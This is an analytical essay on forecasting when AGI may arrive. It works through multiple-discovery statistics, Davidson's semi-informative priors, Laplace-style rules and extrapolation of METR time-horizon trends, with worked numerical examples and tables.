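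That extension now looks doubtful. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, examined four datasets, including Simonton's list of 1,434 multiple discoveries and 880 cases from a database of protein structures. All four had more discoveries with many independent discoverers than a Poisson distribution predicts. One likely reason is that problems differ in difficulty and popularity. Suppose that half of all possible discoveries attract 0.2 discoverers on average and the other half attract 1.8. The overall average is still one, but the share that nobody makes rises from 37% to 49%. A forecaster who doesn't know which kind of problem AGI is should therefore lower the 63% in the first example to 51%.

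Li and colleagues conclude, more optimistically, that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions. Their evidence is weak because the datasets contain only discoveries that somebody made. Their largest new dataset also relies on an indirect measure, which treats highly disruptive papers as versions of the same discovery if they displaced the same earlier work, even if they appeared many years apart.

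Outside famous cases, simultaneous discovery is uncommon. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews several attempts to measure it and concludes that in about 2–3% of academic projects, a rival publishes the same result first. In structural biology the figure was 2.9% of proteins. If a researcher gives up on an idea and the chance that somebody else publishes it stays at 2–3% a year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will have published it after twenty years. Clancy thinks independent discovery is much more common for ideas that researchers already know to be important. AGI is certainly one of these, so it would probably be delayed only slightly if one laboratory stopped working on it. But a new learning method whose value nobody recognises in advance could go unnoticed for decades.

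### Duplication and shared failure

Teams often repeat each other's work without knowing it. Scherer illustrates the waste with a simulated dartboard of 100 squares, each representing a possible research project with its own payoff. A second dart in the same square adds nothing. When he threw 100 darts at random, about 36 landed in squares that he had already hit.

If one unknown square held a breakthrough, those 100 darts would find it about 63% of the time, as in the example with 100 team-years. A planner who aimed each dart at a different square would be certain to find it. So the many-teams formula already includes the duplication that occurs when teams choose projects at random, and subtracting it again would count it twice. But real teams don't choose at random. If everyone aimed at the same half of the board, the chance of finding the breakthrough would fall to 43%. Scherer expects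 this kind of clustering when one organisation runs several projects but favors certain technical approaches.

Some duplication is worth paying for when the outcome of research is uncertain, as *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* argues, but the paper also finds that competing firms may duplicate far more than society should want. A large rise in spending may therefore produce only a small rise in the chance of success if most of the money goes to projects that resemble existing ones.

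A shared obstacle is more damaging than duplication. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the approach all ten teams use cannot work at all. The ten-year chance of success is then 0.5 × 63%, or 32%. Doubling the teams raises it to 43%, and no number of teams can raise it above 50%. In general, if q is the chance that the shared approach is hopeless, the formula becomes

(1 − q) × (1 − exp(−Nrt)).

Halving each team's rate from 1% to 0.5% to account for this possibility gives 39%, which is too high. The error grows over longer periods because the calculated chance keeps climbing towards 100%. Discounting the number of teams has the same limitation. The previous section's rule of thumb, to count five laboratories as two or three, suits overlap in staff and methods but doesn't cover an obstacle that would stop all five.

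Suppose five laboratories each have a 10% hazard rate. The table compares the two adjustments:

| Assumption | Chance within 5 years | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent laboratories | 92% | almost 100% |
| Counted as two and a half laboratories | 71% | 99% |
| Five laboratories, 30% chance that the shared approach fails | 64% | 70% |

The second and third rows differ little over five years but a lot over twenty, so it's worth considering which kind of dependence is present. Models of vaccine development similarly need to account for dependence between candidates that share a technology.

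Teams that share an obstacle may get around it by trying a different approach. If twenty teams split evenly between two approaches, each with an independent 50% chance of being workable, the chance of success within ten years rises from 43% to 53%. An even split is better than keeping everyone on the original approach only if the alternative has more than about a 27% chance of being workable. But moving just two of the twenty teams to an alternative with a 20% chance would still raise the total slightly, from 43.2% to 43.8%.

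In the American atomic bomb programme, for example, the government at first supported five methods of producing material for the bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million, and took four of them into production. Scherer notes that the ranking of the five methods by perceived prospects changed several times between 1940 and 1943. One of the early favorites, separation by centrifuge, proved unworkable at the time, and the government could easily have chosen it if it had backed only one method from the start.

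Shared obstacles also change what a forecaster should learn from failure. If the approach initially has a 50% chance of being workable, ten years of failure by ten teams lower that chance to 27%. The chance of success in the next ten years is then 17%, down from 32% for the first ten. Ten years of failure by twenty teams lower the chance that the approach is workable to 12%, because more attempts have failed. Their combined hazard rate is then 2.4% a year, below the 2.7% for ten teams, even though it started twice as high.

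Hussain finds a similar reversal when firms choose how much to spend. With more rivals, research is more intense at first, but firms lose confidence faster and eventually do less research than they would with fewer rivals. Cold fusion research followed a related pattern after two scientists at the University of Utah announced in 1989 that they had produced fusion energy at room temperature. Many laboratories tried to repeat the experiment, but most failed, and research fell to a low level, kept going by a few enthusiasts.

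Teams can also learn from each other's successes. In a 1991 model by the economist Choi, which Hussain discusses, a firm that completes one stage of a project shows its rivals that the stage is possible, and they speed up. Forecasters who treat teams as independent may therefore underestimate how quickly other laboratories follow once the first of several required ideas appears.

Teams isolated from each other do more varied work. Clancy describes research showing that the topics of papers from the two sides in the First World War grew steadily less similar during the war. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed methods that Americans lacked. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years before he learned that Soviet researchers had worked extensively on similar problems. AI laboratories that keep their methods secret may also try more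 varied ideas, but they will repeat more of each other's failed experiments.

### How many breakthroughs AGI still needs

All these calculations require a value for k, the number of breakthroughs between current AI and AGI, which nobody knows. A forecaster can calculate the chance of success for each possible value of k and average the results, weighted by how likely each value seems.

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) builds a model of this kind to study how people would save if they expected AI to take over human labour, which requires a probability of arrival for each year. The model treats each month as one trial that may produce a breakthrough. If the chance of success per trial were known, the number of trials needed for n breakthroughs would follow a negative binomial distribution, a discrete-time counterpart of the Erlang distribution.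 The model treats that chance as uncertain and gives it a beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1. The number of breakthroughs needed is also uncertain, between a minimum and a maximum. Any probability left after sixty years is assigned to the technology never arriving.

In the standard form of the combined distribution, called negative beta-binomial, one chance of success applies to every breakthrough in the sequence, so if the first is difficult, the others are too. If the ten teams share a rate that is equally likely to be 0.2% or 1.8% a year, instead of exactly 1%, their ten-year chance of finding three ideas rises from 8% to 14%, because the higher rate contributes so much. For one idea, the same uncertainty lowers the chance from 63% to 51%. Open Philanthropy's framework for AGI handles unknown success rates with a related distribution over the effort required.

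Maresca's model doesn't provide independent evidence about when AI will arrive, because he chose its settings to match two existing forecasts, one by Ajeya Cotra and one from the prediction platform Metaculus. People in the model learn only that the technology hasn't arrived yet. Maresca suggests an extension in which they also learn from individual breakthroughs. For anyone who follows AI research, this would be the most valuable part of the model, since seeing one of two missing breakthroughs happen should change a forecast far more than another year without one.

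Evidence about how many breakthroughs AGI still needs comes mainly from researchers' opinions. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that it needed one or two more, according to a summary of a podcast interview (Stellar Moments, *Demis Hassabis*, 2026). *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), the interviewer's own article, quotes him as saying that continuous learning "has not been cracked yet". It also mentions better memory and more efficient use of the context window, the text that a model can consider at one time. In another interview, summarized by Stellar Moments (undated), Hassabis allowed for "maybe a small handful, less than five", including better long-term planning and world models, which are systems that learn to predict how an environment behaves.

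These lists are hard to convert into a value for k. Continual learning and better memory may be one problem or several. Hassabis also gave even odds that transformers alone would be enough for AGI, which seems to conflict with needing further breakthroughs, unless researchers can make some of them within the transformer design. He was speaking in early 2026, and models have improved very quickly since then, so the number of breakthroughs still needed could already be lower.

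Still, a forecast can depend mostly on whether one breakthrough is missing or four. Suppose the whole field makes a breakthrough of the required kind every three years on average, a pace invented for this example. The chance of having all the missing breakthroughs within five years is 81% if one is missing, 50% if two are, 23% if three are and 9% if four are. Doubling the number of researchers would change the forecast less than learning that two breakthroughs are missing rather than four.

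Other researchers' forecasts include assumptions about k, even if unstated. Lifland and colleagues, for example, wrote in November 2026 that AI able to replace a company's whole research staff would probably arrive in 2027. That left about fourteen months. At one breakthrough every three years, the chance of making at least one in that time is 32%, and the chance of making at least two is 6%. If AI assistance has doubled the pace, the figures become 54% and 18%. Their forecast is therefore plausible if at most one breakthrough is missing, but very hard to defend if two are, unless AI has much more than doubled the pace. METR found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, but progress with known methods can speed up without new methods arriving sooner.

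A forecaster who extends a trend should also avoid counting breakthroughs twice. Past gains in AI performance already include the effects of new methods such as the transformer, so extending them assumes that similar methods will keep arriving at about the same pace. Adding extra time for breakthroughs is justified only for abilities the trend doesn't capture. Continual learning would be one if the tests behind the trend never require a model to remember what it learned on an earlier task.

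## Estimating the yearly chance when no one has succeeded yet

Every formula for combining teams requires a success rate, and the 1% a year in the earlier examples was only an illustration. When people have reached a kind of goal many times, a forecaster can divide the number of successes by the number of years of trying. For AGI this gives zero, which can't be right unless AGI is impossible. The forecaster therefore needs another starting point, and the estimate depends heavily on which one they choose.

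### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and began by considering every chance from 0 to 1 equally likely. After n trials with s successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is then

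(s + 1) / (n + 2).

This is the ordinary success rate with two imaginary trials added, one success and one failure, so the estimate is never exactly 0 or 1.

Davidson applies the rule to AGI, counting one trial for each year since the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, the usual starting point of AI research. By the end of 2020, 64 trials had failed, so the rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in 2021. If that trial also fails, the chance for 2022 is 1/67. The chance of no AGI from 2021 through 2036 is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which cancels to 65/81, or about 80%. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is therefore about 20%.

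This estimate is too high. In 1956, Laplace's rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance (1 − 1/11) of arriving within ten, but ambitious research projects rarely succeed so quickly. Under the rule, the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year is past failures. A sensible forecaster would have had doubts before the first failure, and including those doubts lowers the estimate for 2036 as well.

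Another problem is that the estimate depends on the length of a trial. The first trial gets a 50% chance of success however long it lasts, so the chance of AGI within the first ten years rises to 99% with monthly trials and falls to 83% with two-year trials. The effect fades as failures accumulate. Given no success by the end of 2020, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20.0% with monthly trials and 19.8% with yearly trials.

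### A rule that works for any unit of time

In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) remove the rule's dependence on trial length. They imagine two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquakes for ten years. The first treats the decade as one trial and estimates a 67% chance that the next decade will also be quiet. The second uses ten yearly trials and gets 52%. As the trials get shorter, the estimate approaches 50%.

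In general, if nothing has happened in T years, the chance of at least one success in the next t years is

t / (T + t).

For AGI at the end of 2020, this is 16 / (64 + 16), or 20% again. An event that hasn't happened in T years has an even chance of happening in the next T.

Sevilla and Erdil first tried a more principled derivation. They treated successes as random arrivals at an unknown average rate, and looked for a starting assumption about the rate that stays the same whether time is measured in days or years. The only such assumption is to weight each possible rate in proportion to 1 divided by the rate. When there have been no successes, this implies that success will never come, so they added one imaginary success. The result is the same formula as making Laplace's trials infinitely short. A simplified version of Solomonoff induction, a theory that favors patterns a short computer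 program can produce, also gives this formula.

If S successes have occurred in a fixed period of T years, the chance of no further success in the next t years is (1 + t/T) to the power −(S + 1). If the forecaster starts the period at the first success, the exponent is −S, because the period is then certain to contain that success. For example, Chile had earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in 2010, 2014 and 2015. Sevilla and Erdil used the twelve years from the first earthquake to 2022, left that earthquake out of the count, and found a 62% chance of another within seven and a half years.

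The rule still has Laplace's main fault of performing badly when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait. Davidson's example is a building that has stood for a month. The formula gives even odds that it will be gone within another month, although buildings usually last for decades. Sevilla and Erdil accept that their rule has this fault and, like Davidson, recommend using background knowledge in cases like this.

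### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson keeps the repeated trials but lets the forecaster decide how hard the problem looked at the outset. He calls the result a semi-informative prior. A prior is a probability held before considering some evidence, and this one excludes all evidence about how AI systems work and what they can do.

The first input is the first-trial probability, which Davidson writes as 1/N. Laplace's rule has N = 2. For yearly trials, his central choice is N = 300, which means that someone in 1956 should have given AGI a one in 300 chance of arriving within a year. A forecaster can work out N from the chance of success over a longer period. For instance, if a quarter of comparable problems were solved within 20 years, N would be 61.

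The number of virtual successes, v, controls how quickly the forecaster loses hope. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1 / (N + n/v).

Suppose the yearly chance starts at 1/100 and 50 years pass without success. The chance falls to 1/600 if v is 0.1, 1/150 if v is 1, and only 1/105 if v is 10. Davidson thinks a v of 0.1 lowers the chance too much, because 50 years of failure are not very surprising when the chance was 1% a year. He thinks a v of 10 lowers it too little. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1 and mostly uses 1. Sevilla and Erdil would like a more rigorous argument for this choice, but the choice has little effect on the forecast for 2036. In the central case, using 0.5 instead of 1 lowers the forecast from 4.2% to 3.6%.

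The remaining inputs are the start date, before which failures don't count, and the definition of a trial. With one virtual success, the chance of success within the next t trials, after n failures, simplifies to

t / (N + n + t − 1).

In Davidson's central case with yearly trials, N is 300, n is 64 and t is 16. The chance that every trial from 2021 to 2036 fails is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 1 − 363/379, or 4.2%.

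The 64 years of failure contribute little to this low figure. If Davidson had ignored them and left the chance at 1/300 a year, the answer would have been 5.2%. Someone who thought AGI would take centuries learns little from a few decades without it. By this calculation, the failures alone can't justify a very low probability, though people sometimes argue that they show AGI must be far off. To justify one, a forecaster would need to have expected a long wait from the beginning or have direct evidence that AGI is far away.

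For the same reason, the start date matters less than it might seem. Starting in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable, raises the estimate from 4.2% to 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC, because people have always tried to automate their work, lowers it to 0.2% if every year counts equally. But technology advanced very slowly in ancient times. When Davidson weights each year by its technological progress, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 counts as only 139 modern years, and the estimate is 3.1%. A late start has a larger effect when N is small, because the excluded years of failure would have lowered the estimate more. With N = 100, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the estimate from 8.9% to 12%.

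### Counting research instead of years

Calendar years are a crude measure of effort, because far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. To justify counting 1% rises in total researcher-years instead, Davidson uses an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research produces technological progress:

dA/dt = δ L A^φ.

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ describes how past progress affects present research. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries make researchers more productive, and if it is negative, each researcher achieves less because the easy ideas have already been found.

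Dividing both sides by A^φ and adding up over time gives

A^(1−φ) / (1 − φ) = δR,

where R is the total number of researcher-years so far. It follows that A = kR^m, where k is a constant and m = 1/(1 − φ). A 1% rise in R therefore always multiplies A by 1.01^m, whatever the size of the field. If φ is 0.5, for example, m is 2 and technology advances by 2.01% each time.

The derivation needs φ to be less than 1. Davidson points out that if φ were 1 or more, the growing research workforces of the twentieth century would have made technology improve ever faster, which did not happen. He also assumes that each 1% rise in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. This is a judgement. He rejects the alternative of giving each equal absolute increase in A the same chance, because impressive breakthroughs don't seem to become more frequent with each successive 1% of progress, and because he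 is uncertain by several orders of magnitude about how much effort AGI will take.

Treating every researcher-year as a trial would have odd results. In a field growing by 11% a year, about half of all researcher-years fall within the last seven years, so the forecast would concentrate on a short period for no good reason. Even after a thousand years of failure in a field that kept growing, the estimated chance of success in the next year would be no lower than before.

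The new trials also need a first-trial probability. Davidson sets it so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, his benchmark for ordinary research, gets the same forecast as it would with yearly trials. At that pace, total researcher-years rise by 1% about 4.2 times a year. At the 11% he assumes for AI, they do so about 10.5 times, or 2.5 times as often. One year of AI research therefore counts as two and a half ordinary years. The 64 years to 2020 become 160 failures, the next 16 years become 40 trials, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is

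40 / (300 + 160 + 40 − 1) = 40/499 = 8.0%.

The forecast doesn't quite double even though trials come 2.5 times as fast, mainly because there are also 2.5 times as many failures to learn from.

### Counting computing power

A trial can also be a 1% rise in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. To compare this with research effort, Davidson uses an OpenAI analysis of a standard image-recognition test. Better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Total researcher-years roughly doubled in that time if they grew by 11% a year. He concludes that one doubling of research is worth about five doublings of computing power.

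An ordinary year of research then corresponds to a rise of about 23% in computation. Davidson measures the rise since 1956 by starting with a spending level of one dollar and ending with the roughly $4.6 million that OpenAI spent to train its language model GPT-3 in 2020. Computing also became about a hundred billion times cheaper over this period. Together, the higher spending and lower price equal roughly 190 ordinary years of failure. He expects the price to fall by another factor of 100 by 2036. If the largest training run then costs $100 million, there will have been about 37 more trials, and the chance of AGI is 7%. If it costs $100 billion, there will have been about 69, and the chance is about 12%.

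He averages this approach with three based on biology. One assumes an even chance of AGI by the time a training run uses as much computation as a human brain performs in its first 30 years, about 10^24 operations. Another assumes the same chance by the time a run uses as much as all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history performed, about 10^41, and starts counting trials at 10^21, enough to run a brain for two weeks. The last spreads 80% of the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between 10^21 and 10^41 and leaves 20% for higher amounts. The average of all four approaches, with equal weight on low and high spending, is 15%.

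The evolutionary version gives a higher probability than the 30-year version (about 17% compared with 12%), although it assumes that AGI needs far more computation. This is because it starts counting failures at 10^21 operations, a level researchers had passed only recently, so there were hardly any to count. The 30-year version implied an even chance of AGI by about 2020, so the absence of AGI by then lowers its forecast considerably.

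### The combined range

Davidson's final estimates mix the versions and reserve some probability for AGI being impossible:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability (yearly trials) | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Initial weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on computing power | 0% | 30% | 40% |
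| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Weight on a late start date | 0% | 15% | 80% |
| **Chance of AGI by 2036** | **1%** | **8%** | **18%** |
| **Chance of AGI by 2100** | **5%** | **20%** | **35%** |

He chose the weights by intuition and then adjusted them for the absence of AGI. For example, suppose a forecaster in 1956 gives equal weight to yearly first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. By 2020 the weight on 1/10 has fallen to 7%, because AGI would very probably have arrived already if the probability were that high, and the weight on 1/1000 has risen to 56%. The forecast for 2036 is 5.4%, compared with 9.5% if the weights had stayed equal.

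If a forecaster allows for the possibility that AGI is impossible, a more optimistic first-trial probability can lower the forecast. With an initial 20% chance that AGI is impossible and the other 80% on a first-trial probability of 1/50, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 7.9%. Replacing 1/50 with 1/10 lowers it to 5.9%, because 64 years of failure then raise the probability that AGI is impossible to 67%. Davidson takes this as a strong reason to reject first-trial probabilities above 1/20.

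His central distribution is extremely wide. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to the method, it reaches 10% in about 2044 and doesn't reach 50% until after 2100. (The guide gives the first-trial probability as 4%, but this is the resulting chance of AGI by 2036. The input is 1/300.)

### Where one in 300 comes from

The first-trial probability affects the forecast more than any other input, and its basis is weak. With yearly trials, 1/3000 gives 0.5% for 2036 and 1/50 gives 12%. Davidson looks for limits in four reference classes:

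| Reference class | Implied first-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2036 | Influence on his choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; estimates of 1/300 and 1/50 | Above 0.5%; 4% and 12% | Most |
| Technology that transforms work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 8% | Some |
| Other major technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020 | Below 1/100, or more strictly 1/300 | Below 9%, or 4% | Little |
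| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | About 6% | Least |

For the first class, Davidson lists 11 achievements, which took a median of 75 years. Some were much faster. Physicists didn't know about the strong nuclear force in 1930, yet the United States had an atomic bomb by 1945. Because the list includes only successes, it can't show how often such efforts fail. Davidson tries to correct for this by assuming a 25% chance of success within a hundred years, which gives a yearly chance of 1/300. His more optimistic figure assumes 50% within fifty years. The list doesn't determine how large the correction should be, so estimates from this class, the most influential one, vary more than twentyfold.

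Only two technological transformations in the past 10,000 years are clear cases, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions, which averages to one every 5,000 years. Davidson instead assumes that the chance of a transformation in a given year is proportional to that year's technological progress. Because progress has sped up so much, this puts the chance of a transformation in 1957 between 1/130 and 1/40, at least 38 times the simple average. He treats this as an upper limit for AGI, since other technologies could also cause the next transformation. Anyone who doubts the assumption about progress could defend a far lower limit.

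Davidson checks the method against other major technologies under development. If he gives AGI a fair chance because a scientific field is pursuing it, he should do the same for other ambitious goals. He supposes that researchers were pursuing ten transformative technologies in 2020 and expects fewer than 0.5 of them, on average, to arrive within ten years. This rules out first-trial probabilities much above 1/100, but both the number of technologies and the expected number of arrivals are guesses.

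The mathematical conjectures have the best data. The research group AI Impacts collected it, but Davidson doubts that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI. Reviewers proposed other classes, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold. A forecaster who gave serious weight to the ancient ambitions as a reference class would choose a much lower first-trial probability.

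Davidson combined the classes without a formula, settling on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 with 1/300 as his best single figure. He added that others could reasonably differ by at least a factor of three in either direction. Dividing or multiplying 1/300 by three changes the yearly-trial estimate for 2036 from 4.2% to 1.6% or 8.9%, so the 4.2% is best read as "a few percent".

### Whether inventions come from repeated trials

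Some critics reject the assumption that every trial has the same chance of success. They point out that inventors in ancient Greece could not have made an electric light bulb in hundreds of years of trying, because they lacked the materials and the theory. By the late nineteenth century, dozens of designs worked. If the chance of success is practically zero until the prerequisites exist and then rises steeply, the "first trial" has no meaningful probability and can't be used to estimate the chance of success on the hundredth. Defenders answer that a lot of invention is trial and error. Thomas Edison tested thousands of materials for his bulb's filament and might have found a good one much earlier. The critics accept this for Edison's own search but say that search covers only the last few years of a much longer effort.

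They are right about the early years, because Davidson's basic model, taken literally, makes 1957 the single most likely year for AGI. He suggests that anyone troubled by this could choose a later start date or assume that AGI requires several separate achievements. He tried the second option, keeping the chance of AGI within the first hundred years at 25%. With two independent requirements, the estimate for 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4%, and with a hundred it rises to 6.9%. Requiring more achievements makes success less likely in the early decades, so more of the 25% falls later.

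Appendix 12 of his report offers a more general defence. The trials, Davidson argues, are only a convenient way to produce a curve showing how likely AGI is to arrive at each point, and the curve can be judged on its own. In the central case, the chance that AGI arrives in exactly the nth year, as seen from 1956, is about

299 / (299 + n)².

This probability falls very slowly, from 0.23% for 2020 to 0.21% for 2036. Another smooth curve with the same total probability over the first century would give a similar probability for the period between those dates. Davidson expects other reasonable models to change the answer by less than a factor of two if they use the same assumptions about the initial difficulty, what past failures show and the growth of research effort, though he says the argument isn't conclusive.

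This argument is persuasive for someone who knows nothing about the state of the field, but it depends heavily on the condition about initial difficulty. If the forecaster instead fixes a low probability for the first 500 years, adding requirements can reduce the estimate for 2036. Information about which requirements remain matters even more. With Laplace's 50% first-trial probability for each requirement, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20% if one is outstanding, 4% if two are and 0.8% if three are. Davidson's models with several requirements agree with his basic one because they don't use this information and assume only that at least one achievement is still missing.

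Academic reviewers Alan Hajek and Jeremy Strasser raised related problems. Davidson discusses the use of independent trials at greater length in his reply to them, and credits them with connecting virtual successes to reference classes. If AGI closely resembles one class whose members are all about equally hard, a forecaster can be confident in the first-trial probability and use more virtual successes. Fewer are appropriate if AGI loosely resembles several very different classes. Davidson's four classes have little in common, so his preference for one or fewer virtual successes makes sense by this standard.

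He also had not tested the method on historical cases. He suggested collecting the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important and checking how well the method would have predicted them. Without such a test, nobody knows whether events it gives an 8% chance happen about 8% of the time.

### Using the estimate in December 2026

Davidson acknowledged that his method does not account for how close AI is to AGI or how fast it is improving, which some people consider the most important evidence. In 2021 he thought this omission made the estimates for the next few years too high, because the best systems were far less capable than AGI. He suggested correcting for this by assuming that AGI would not arrive before some later date. Ruling out AGI until the end of 2025 lowered his central estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%.

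Repeating the calculation now gives similarly low figures. With yearly trials, there have been 70 failures and ten years remain, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 10/379, or 2.6%. The researcher-year version gives 5.0% if growth has stayed at 11%. The time-invariant rule gives 10/80, or 12.5%. Most of the decline since 2021 comes from the shorter time remaining, as the chance for the next year with yearly trials has barely changed, from 1/364 to 1/370.

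These numbers are much too low to use as final forecasts. Since 2021, AI systems have gone from writing passable text to completing software projects that take skilled people a day or more, but the calculation includes this period only as six more years without AGI. Leaving out such evidence now makes the near-term estimates too low, though it once made them too high. Some of the inputs are also out of date. Davidson's central case assumes that the largest training run of 2036 will cost $1 billion. That looks far too low now that Anthropic alone spends many times that on computing every quarter, even if the money covers much more than one run.

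The estimate can still serve as a starting point for weighing the newer evidence. Suppose a forecaster begins with the 5.0% from the researcher-year version and judges the progress since 2021 to be 20 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't (20 is an invented figure). Multiplying the starting odds of about 1 to 19 by 20 gives 20 to 19, a probability of 51%. With a first-trial probability of 1/1000 the result would be 30%, and with 1/100 it would be 65%. Disagreement about the first-trial probability therefore still matters, but a forecaster who ends up at 1% today must either consider the recent progress almost irrelevant or have other strong evidence that AGI is far away.

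Davidson says the method is less useful when people can measure how far they have come towards a goal and how fast they are moving. It suits breakthroughs that give little warning, such as a new learning method as important as the transformer. The transformer appeared in June 2017, nine and a half years ago. If nothing since then has been as important, Sevilla and Erdil's rule gives a 34% chance of a successor within the next five years. The count of years starts with the transformer, so the transformer itself doesn't count as evidence of the rate. If one method published since 2017 later proves to have been equally important, the estimate should already be 57%.

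## Extending a measured trend to a threshold

Where forecasters can measure progress towards a breakthrough, they can choose a measure, fit its growth, decide what level counts as the breakthrough, and calculate when the trend will reach that level. If the measure doubles at a steady pace,

time remaining = doubling time × log₂(threshold / current level).

A score of 10 that doubles every year reaches 80 after three years and 160 after four, so doubling the threshold from 80 to 160 adds only one year to the wait. Small errors in the threshold therefore change the forecast date little, but AI forecasters are often unsure of the threshold by a factor of a thousand, which is about ten doublings, or ten years at this rate.

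### How well past trends have continued

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this kind of forecast on the costs of many technologies. They generalize Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years or so, to any cost that falls by a roughly constant percentage each year. If yₜ is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t, their model is

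yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ.

Here μ is the average yearly change and nₜ is a random shock with standard deviation K. This model, called a random walk with drift, differs from a straight line fitted to the data because shocks last. If a shortage raises the price by 20% one year, someone who fits a line expects the price to fall back to the line, while Farmer and Lafond expect the average yearly change to continue from the new level.

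To forecast τ years ahead, they estimate μ from the last m yearly changes and add τ times that estimate to the latest value. The forecast goes wrong in two ways. New shocks accumulate, which adds τ to the average squared error, and the estimate of μ is slightly off, which adds τ²/m. In units of K², the average squared error is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m),

where the first factor allows for K being an estimate too. With five yearly changes, the typical error (the square root of this) is 1.5K one year ahead and 7.7K ten years ahead. With sixteen changes, the ten-year error falls to 4.3K.

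Farmer and Lafond checked the formula with a hindcast. They collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to industrial chemicals and beer, and kept the 53 that showed statistically significant improvement. For each possible starting year, they used only the previous five changes in cost to forecast every later year on record. This gave 6,391 forecasts up to twenty years ahead.

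The errors grew with forecast distance as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because yearly changes are correlated: unusually fast progress in one year tends to continue into the next. Adding a single correlation parameter of 0.63 for all technologies made the model match the errors at almost every distance. Farmer and Lafond chose this value to fit the errors, so the match in overall size is weak evidence for the model. The match across twenty distances is stronger evidence, because a single parameter could easily have failed to fit them all. Longer records gave better forecasts, at least up to sixteen yearly changes, the most they tried. Forecasts more than eleven years ahead were slightly optimistic.

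Solar panel prices had fallen by about 10% a year, and the model gave a 5% chance that they would be higher in 2030 than in 2013. Without the correlation, the same calculation gives about 1%.

One weakness of the hindcast is that Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full record to decide whether it was improving, which nobody could have done at the time. One of the 13 technologies they dropped was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. Their results show how steadily costs fall in technologies that keep improving, so a forecaster extending an AI trend should add some chance that it stops.

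Adding data on effort may not improve much on a plain time trend. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared such a trend with Wright's law, which ties cost to the total units produced so far. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, and when one method missed badly, the other usually missed in the same direction by a similar amount.

### METR's time horizons

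The most widely used trend of this kind in AI is METR's time horizon. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project as calling METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs." According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organization times skilled people on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, then has an AI agent attempt each task six times. It fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time people take, and the horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%.

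In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated that the best public models had a horizon of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Suppose the threshold is one working month, or 167 hours (a 2,000-hour working year divided by twelve). The horizon must grow 6.2-fold to reach it. That is 2.6 doublings, which would take between nine and ten months, so the horizon would reach the threshold in September 2027.

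The table shows the wait in months for other thresholds and doubling times. Redwood Research measured a doubling time of about 135 days, or 4.4 months, during 2025. The seven-month figure comes from METR's original data for 2019 to 2025.

| Threshold | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 4.4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 22 | 28 | 43 |
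| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 34 | 42 | 67 |

At the current pace, each tenfold increase in the threshold adds a year. At the older pace it adds almost two.

*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, gives a reason to expect slower growth. It found growth of about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and attributed the increase to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a sizable share of computing budgets. A doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November. If the doubling time returned to seven months in May 2027, the one-month threshold would move from September to December 2027.

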